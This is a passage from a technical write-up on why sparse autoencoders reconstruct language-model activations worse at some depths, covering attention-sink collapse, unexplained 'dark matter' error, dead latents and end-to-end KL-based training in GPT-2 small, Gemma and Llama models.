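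By other measures, the middle layers are almost one-dimensional. For example, the participation ratio is 1.2 at the middle of Pythia-410M. The two results can come from similar data. If one of 1,000 directions has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank is about 720 but the participation ratio is 1.2. The participation ratio is lower because it uses variances, which give the largest direction far more weight.

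Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive first-token activation forces this kind of collapse. Let *c* be the squared norm of the first token divided by the summed squared norms of all the others, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with it. One direction then holds at least this share of the total squared length:

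$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

When *c* is large, the share is close to 1 whatever the other tokens look like.

In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the activations, a measure of how many directions share their squared length, normally drops to 0.02 in the middle layers. Removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token eliminated that token's massive activation and kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5, so the apparent simplicity of the middle layers comes largely from one token.

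### Error that more latents do not remove

Part of an activation may not be well described by a sparse sum. If that part is larger at some depths, the reconstruction error there will be higher at any width, and adding latents will reduce it less. Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 has an error floor of nearly a fifth of the variance, which suggests that such a part exists, but the fit covers only one depth.

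Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance of SAEs "dark matter" and split it in two. They fit the matrix *B* that best predicts the SAE's error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n$$

The SAE's error vector is split into a linear error, *Bx*, where *x* is the activation, and a nonlinear error, *n*, which is the remainder. The experiment used 1,024-token texts from the Pile and left out the first 200 positions, where reconstruction is easier. *Bx* accounted for 15% to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. The SAE's shrinkage would explain only part of this linear error, because *Bx* had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation.

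At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Extrapolating the layer 20 trend suggests that some linear error would remain even at unlimited width. Wide and narrow SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mainly of features the SAE hasn't learned and a dense component of the activation, while the nonlinear error comes mainly from the SAE's mistakes in choosing latents and their strengths. To check this, they added noise to artificial activations built from SAE latents. Noise in the activation showed up almost entirely in their estimate of the dense component, with a correlation of 0.98, and noise in the reconstruction showed up in the nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90.

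Two further experiments at layer 20 only partly support this account. New SAEs trained on the error reconstructed the nonlinear part less well (FVU 0.59) than the linear part (FVU 0.54), as expected if the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. But when the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, total FVU fell by 3% to 5% while the nonlinear error hardly changed. A better search should have reduced the nonlinear error if the encoder's choices were its main source.

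They predicted the size of the error at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions were poor in the first few layers, explained 80% to 95% of the variance through most of the model, and got much worse in the last few layers, so the composition of the error seems to change at both ends. They split the error vector at only three layers of each Gemma model. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAE width increased, though few SAEs were available at those layers.

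The reconstruction errors that Delisle and Tan measured allow a rough check on more models. The table shows how much content FVU falls from a narrower SAE to a wider one at the same layer. The narrower SAEs and the depths are the same as in the first table.

| Model | Increase in width | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4× | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8× | 36% | 19% | 25% |
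| Gemma 3 1B | 4× | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4× | 17% | 14% | 14% |

The middle layer gains least from a wider SAE in all three Gemma models and ties with the late layer in Llama. In the two Gemma 2 models, the wider SAEs have a lower L0 than the narrower ones. This difference is smallest at the middle layer, so comparing SAEs at equal L0 would probably widen the gap between the middle layer's gain and the others. The pattern is consistent with the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in the middle of Gemma 2. It could also arise if many latents in the wide middle-layer SAEs went unused.

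### The turn towards the next token

Near the output, only information that helps predict the next token is still needed. If only a few continuations are likely, a few directions might describe most of the activation, so reconstruction error should fall in the last layers. The loss could still rise, because few layers remain to correct an error there.

GPT-2 small behaves this way over its last two layers. Studies of intrinsic dimension indirectly support the same pattern in larger models. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), the average dimension rose until the middle layers and then fell, which the paper attributes to the model condensing its information to map it to the vocabulary. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) examined Llama and Mistral models answering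 questions with a single letter. The dimension in late layers was lower in set-ups where the activations grouped more clearly by answer letter.

The simplification is not general, though. Cheng and colleagues found a second peak near the end of all five models, which is inconsistent with a steady decline. In the first table, the late layers are about 85% of the way through the model, and none has a lower content FVU than the early layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the final phase, in which token norms become more equal and the model refines its prediction, in roughly the last 15% of layers. Any simplification may therefore begin only after the depths that Delisle and Tan tested.

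At the final layer itself, ordinary FVU is a poor guide. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 93% of the variance at layer 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last. Suppose that an SAE reproduces this direction perfectly and leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained at both layers. Its FVU is then

$$0.07 \times 0.20 \approx 0.014, \qquad 0.89 \times 0.20 \approx 0.18$$

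The error would seem to jump twelvefold even though the SAE captured the rest of the activation equally well. This problem may also affect the last-layer results that Lawson and colleagues left out of their single-layer comparisons. It affects OpenAI's errors for GPT-2 small less, because OpenAI scales each token's vector to length 1.

The same Pythia-1.4B experiment supports the second half of the explanation. With SAEs of equal width and *k*, the spliced loss was 3.25 nats at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. Splicing at the last layer therefore added about 0.44 nats more than splicing at the middle one. These losses depend on both the reconstruction error and the model's sensitivity to it, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

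### Undertraining and dead latents

The difficulty may also come from training, since SAEs with the same training budget can end up further from convergence at some layers than at others. If this were the main cause, longer training would bring the layers' errors closer together.

In GPT-2 small, error is lowest at the early layers and rises with depth. Undertraining can't explain this rise, because SAEs at the early layers converge more slowly than those at later layers. The retraining in the Pythia log covered only the middle layer of each model, so it can't test whether undertraining explains differences between depths.

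Dead latents, which never activate, are a separate problem. Wang and colleagues compared three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, training each residual-stream SAE on 800 million tokens. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the share of dead latents at each layer was as follows.

| Layer | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

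At low L0, the middle layer has by far the most dead latents. Across attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, Wang and colleagues found that sites with a lower effective rank have more dead latents. This does not explain why the middle layer has the most, because the three residual-stream layers have almost the same effective rank.

Dead latents also limit the benefit of extra width. At an L0 of 32, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents nearly quadruples the number of live latents at layer 23 but only doubles it at layer 15. A similar imbalance in the Gemma SAEs could make their middle layers benefit least from extra width, even if the dense component is no larger there.

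Dead latents probably have a modest effect on error. On attention outputs at layer 15, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary TopK SAEs, in which about half of the 32,768 latents were dead, with SAEs trained with an extra term to revive them. Reviving nearly all the dead latents lowered the squared error by only 3%, and initializing the latents in the directions that the activations use lowered it by 5%. If the residual stream responds similarly, dead latents can't explain the 36% gap in content FVU between layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3 8B, but they could change the order of layers with nearly equal errors.

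The training recipe also matters. Wang and colleagues found that in Llama Scope, which lowers *k* gradually during training, the SAEs with the most dead latents were those on attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. The hardest layer to reconstruct could therefore differ between two suites for the same model if one leaves many latents dead at the middle layers.

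## What training on the model's output changes at each depth

Training an SAE on the model's predictions instead of on squared error cuts delta loss by about 60% at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small, but by about 40% at layer 10, at equal width and L0. Squared error weights all directions equally, while the model's loss is more sensitive to some than to others. A large cut therefore suggests that training on squared error used much of the SAE's capacity for parts of the activation that barely affect the later layers. If training on predictions hardly helps at some layer, the limit there is more likely that the sparse code has too few active latents to represent what the later layers use.

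### Three objectives in GPT-2 small

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on the residual stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens. Joseph Bloom's SAEs numbered 2, 6 and 10 were trained at the same points in the residual stream.

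The ordinary SAEs minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty. End-to-end SAEs drop the squared error. Each training step splices in the SAE, with the model's weights frozen, and adjusts it to reduce the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \varphi\,\|f\|_1$$

A variant also penalizes changes to the residual stream at later layers. With $x_k$ for the normal stream at layer *k*, $\hat{x}_k$ for the stream after the splice and *N* for the number of layers, its loss is

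$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \varphi\,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{x}_k-x_k\|^2$$

The sum starts one layer after the splice, so even this variant ignores the squared error at the splice itself.

The table compares SAEs with roughly similar delta loss. Each cell gives L0, followed by delta loss in brackets.

| Layer | Ordinary | KL only | KL and later layers |
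|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

The ordinary SAEs use about two to two and a half times as many active latents as the SAEs trained on the model's output. The next table therefore compares delta loss between runs that Braun and colleagues list as having similar L0. The match is loose at layer 10, so the fifth column estimates an ordinary SAE's delta loss at exactly the same L0, using a power law through the two ordinary SAEs listed for each layer.

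| Layer | Objective | L0 | Delta loss | Ordinary SAE at that L0 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | KL only | 18.6 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 57% |
| 2 | KL and later layers | 17.9 | 0.039 | 0.105 | 63% |
| 6 | KL only | 39.7 | 0.099 | 0.245 | 60% |
| 6 | KL and later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.263 | 53% |
| 10 | KL only | 62.3 | 0.131 | 0.228 | 42% |
| 10 | KL and later layers | 70.2 | 0.144 | 0.211 | 32% |

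The higher L0 at layer 10 doesn't explain its smaller reduction. At layer 6, both kinds of end-to-end SAE added less than 45% of the loss that the ordinary SAE added for L0s from 50 to 300, a range that includes the layer 10 values. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because runs with a second random seed gave similar results. The rows with later-layer terms are harder to compare across depths, because the researchers set β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but to 0.05 at layer 10.

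Undertraining doesn't explain the ordinary SAEs' disadvantage either, at least at layer 6. Neither doubling their training data nor widening them to 76,800 latents noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and delta loss.

KL-only training removes a smaller share of the loss at layer 10 than at the other layers, but its benefit there is about as large when measured in L0. To match the delta loss of the KL-only SAEs in the first table, an ordinary SAE would need about 1.9 times their L0 at layer 2, 2.5 times at layer 6 and 2.3 times at layer 10. The share of loss removed is smaller at layer 10 because extra latents reduce the loss less there. Between the two ordinary SAEs at each layer, delta loss falls as L0 to the power −1.3 at layer 2, −0.95 at layer 6 and −0.65 at layer 10.

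### A direction the model barely uses

Layer 10 also provides an example of wasted capacity. The direction of greatest variance there is almost exactly the direction of the first token's massive activation. At all positions except the first, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text. The KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the top 30 principal directions.

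The ordinary SAE still reproduces this component accurately at every position. The SAE trained on KL and later layers reproduces it well at the first position, where the correlation between input and output is 0.996, but poorly elsewhere, where the correlation is 0.26. In a map of the two SAEs' latents, one cluster of latents that point partly away from this direction contained 593 from the ordinary SAE and 2 from the other. Those 593 are about 2% of the ordinary SAE's live latents, so this direction can account for only part of the difference.

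### The rise with depth remains

In GPT-2 small, ordinary SAEs with L0 between 69 and 75 have a delta loss of 0.016 nats at layer 2, 0.144 at layer 6 and 0.202 at layer 10. Training on KL and later layers changes these to 0.015, 0.124 and 0.144. With this training, delta loss is still nearly ten times as high at layer 10 as at layer 2, and the gap would be wider at equal L0 because the layer 10 SAE has about twice as many active latents.

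The ordinary objective therefore raises delta loss at all three depths but does not cause the rise between them. The remaining loss could come from the limits of a sparse code, the later layers' greater sensitivity to the errors, or the ReLU design and L1 penalty that all these SAEs share.

The slopes also affect the earlier adjustment of Bloom's profile, which used an exponent of −0.6 at every layer. With the layer-2 exponent of −1.3, Bloom's layer-2 SAE would add about 0.014 nats at an L0 of 60, instead of 0.03. The added loss therefore probably rises more steeply through the first half of GPT-2 small than it does in the adjusted profile.

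### A short fine-tune on output and squared error

End-to-end training is expensive, because every step needs passes through the language model, and it took two to three and a half times as long in GPT-2 small. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposes training on squared error as usual and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* gives a slightly more general form of the loss:

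$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{D_{\text{KL}} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and β sets the relative weight of the KL term. Setting β to 1 gives Karvonen's version. The training code recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. Ignoring the tiny number in the denominator, the gradient is

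$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\left(\nabla\ln\text{MSE} + \beta\,\nabla\ln D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

A 1% fall in KL divergence therefore counts β times as much as a 1% fall in squared error, whatever the size of either. This matters for comparisons across depth because a fixed weight could balance the two terms differently at each layer. Karvonen found that the ratio between them varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalized.

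The fine-tune reduced delta loss by 20% to 50%. The main tests used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, at four values of *k* from 20 to 160, and one SAE for Pythia-160M. The paper specifies only one depth, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is the model's midpoint, so the 20% to 50% range doesn't show how the benefit changes with layer.

The results depended on sparsity. At *k* = 20, the fine-tune had not converged after 25 million tokens and did worse than full end-to-end training. At *k* = 160, ordinary training alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, though the fine-tune still helped.

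McDougall and colleagues applied their version to a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but they don't report which layers they used or what share of the delta loss it removed. *ScopeSAE* (2026) fine-tunes only the decoder, for about 20 million tokens with the KL weight fixed at 0.1. This is a useful control because the same latents stay active at the same strengths, so any improvement must come from the decoder. However, the method chooses a layer separately for each token, so an average over tokens mixes results from different depths.

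### What the fine-tune repairs

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen obtained more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning with a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, meaning that each weight matrix could change along only two directions.

Another experiment left the SAE alone and added a small trainable map after it:

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

Here *U* and *V* are thin matrices, so their product has low rank. This map achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE, and adding it to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further improvement. Because the map takes only the reconstruction as input, it can't restore anything the SAE left out. More than half of the gain at this layer therefore comes from giving later layers the same information in a more usable form, for example by strengthening directions that those layers use.

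This makes a fall in delta loss weaker evidence that the latents were badly chosen. An ordinary SAE can have mostly useful latents and still make a systematic error that training on the model's output quickly corrects. That error is unlikely to be poor reconstruction of the direction of greatest variance, since the bypass that Delisle and Tan tested lowered delta loss by only 5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The end-to-end results for GPT-2 small may include a similar, or possibly larger, correction, because ordinary ReLU SAEs also shrink the vectors they reconstruct. At positions after the first token, the ordinary SAEs in the first table returned vectors with 98% of the original length at layer 2, 92% at layer 6 and 91% at layer 10.

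### Adapting the model to the SAE

A third approach, also from 2025, keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model around it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a low-rank addition to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

In tests on Gemma Scope SAEs at more than one layer, training on the model's output removed 30% to 55% of delta loss. That range also covers different widths, sparsities and model sizes, so it can't show a trend with depth.

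Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model using LoRA, for a TopK SAE (*k* = 80) at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each method used 25 million tokens, and the LoRA updates had rank 16. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers, and much better than adapting only the layers after the splice.

Updates to layers before the splice can make the activation easier to encode. With ReLU SAEs, they can also raise L0, which lowers delta loss without any real improvement. Updates after the splice train later layers to work with the SAE's errors. Their weaker result suggests that, at this depth, retraining the later layers can provide only part of the benefit of a better SAE. The benefit of retraining might shrink towards the output, because fewer layers remain to adapt after a later splice, but the comparison covers only the midpoint.

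### Do the later layers compensate?

One objection to training on the model's output is that the SAE may learn to write vectors that lead the later layers to the right prediction through different computations, without representing the original activation any better. Freezing the later layers stops them from adapting to the SAE, but it doesn't prevent this problem because the SAE can still learn to exploit how they respond to its output.

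In GPT-2 small, splicing in SAEs trained only on KL divergence at layers 2, 6 and 10 left much larger errors in the later residual stream than splicing in ordinary SAEs with similar delta loss. Two runs at layer 6 with different random seeds also learned quite different latent directions, so many sets of directions can evidently produce nearly the same predictions.

Their reconstructions are also far too short. At positions after the first token, they had 67% of the original length at layer 2, 31% at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. Training favors this shrinkage because shorter vectors incur a smaller L1 penalty and layer norm corrects much of the difference in length before the next sublayer. However, the shrinkage still leaves the stream too small relative to later sublayers' outputs.

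The SAEs with later-layer terms provide the best evidence against the objection. Their errors in the residual stream at later layers were very similar to those of ordinary SAEs, and their latents were stable across seeds at layer 6. They still removed 63% of delta loss at layer 2 and 53% at layer 6, so most of the gain at those layers doesn't depend on taking a different route through the model. The evidence is weaker at layer 10. The reduction there was 32%, the later-layer terms had a much smaller weight, and few layers remained in which a different route could show up.

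Even these SAEs reconstruct the activation at the splice less accurately than the ordinary ones. Part of the difference is in the length of the reconstructed vectors, but Braun and colleagues found that the vectors' directions were also less accurate. The comparison favours the ordinary SAEs because they had about twice as many active latents. The less accurate reconstruction also fits the purpose of the training, which lets an SAE ignore components that the model doesn't use.

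The squared-error term in Karvonen's fine-tune limits the same problem. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training on KL alone gave almost the same validation loss as training on both terms but significantly worse squared error, a difference that delta loss alone would not have shown.

Tests of the latents themselves give mixed results. In GPT-2 small, automated interpretability scores did not differ between ordinary SAEs and those with later-layer terms at similar L0. At similar delta loss, the SAEs with later-layer terms scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained end to end from the start did worse than ordinary ones on several SAEBench measures of how well latents isolate concepts, despite similar loss. The short fine-tune improved some scores and lowered others. The SAEBench scores are uncertain, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks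 Reliable?* (2026) found that some of the metrics get worse as an SAE trains.

Compensation is a greater risk when several trained components operate in the same run, because later ones can learn to undo the errors of earlier ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains a sparse component for the MLP at every layer, so it also penalizes errors in the hidden states. In addition, it passes those states through the original model's remaining layers and penalizes differences in the predictions. With a single residual-stream splice, this last penalty would only repeat the KL term, because the remaining layers are already the original ones. Comparing the later residual streams directly, as the later-layer terms do, is more informative.
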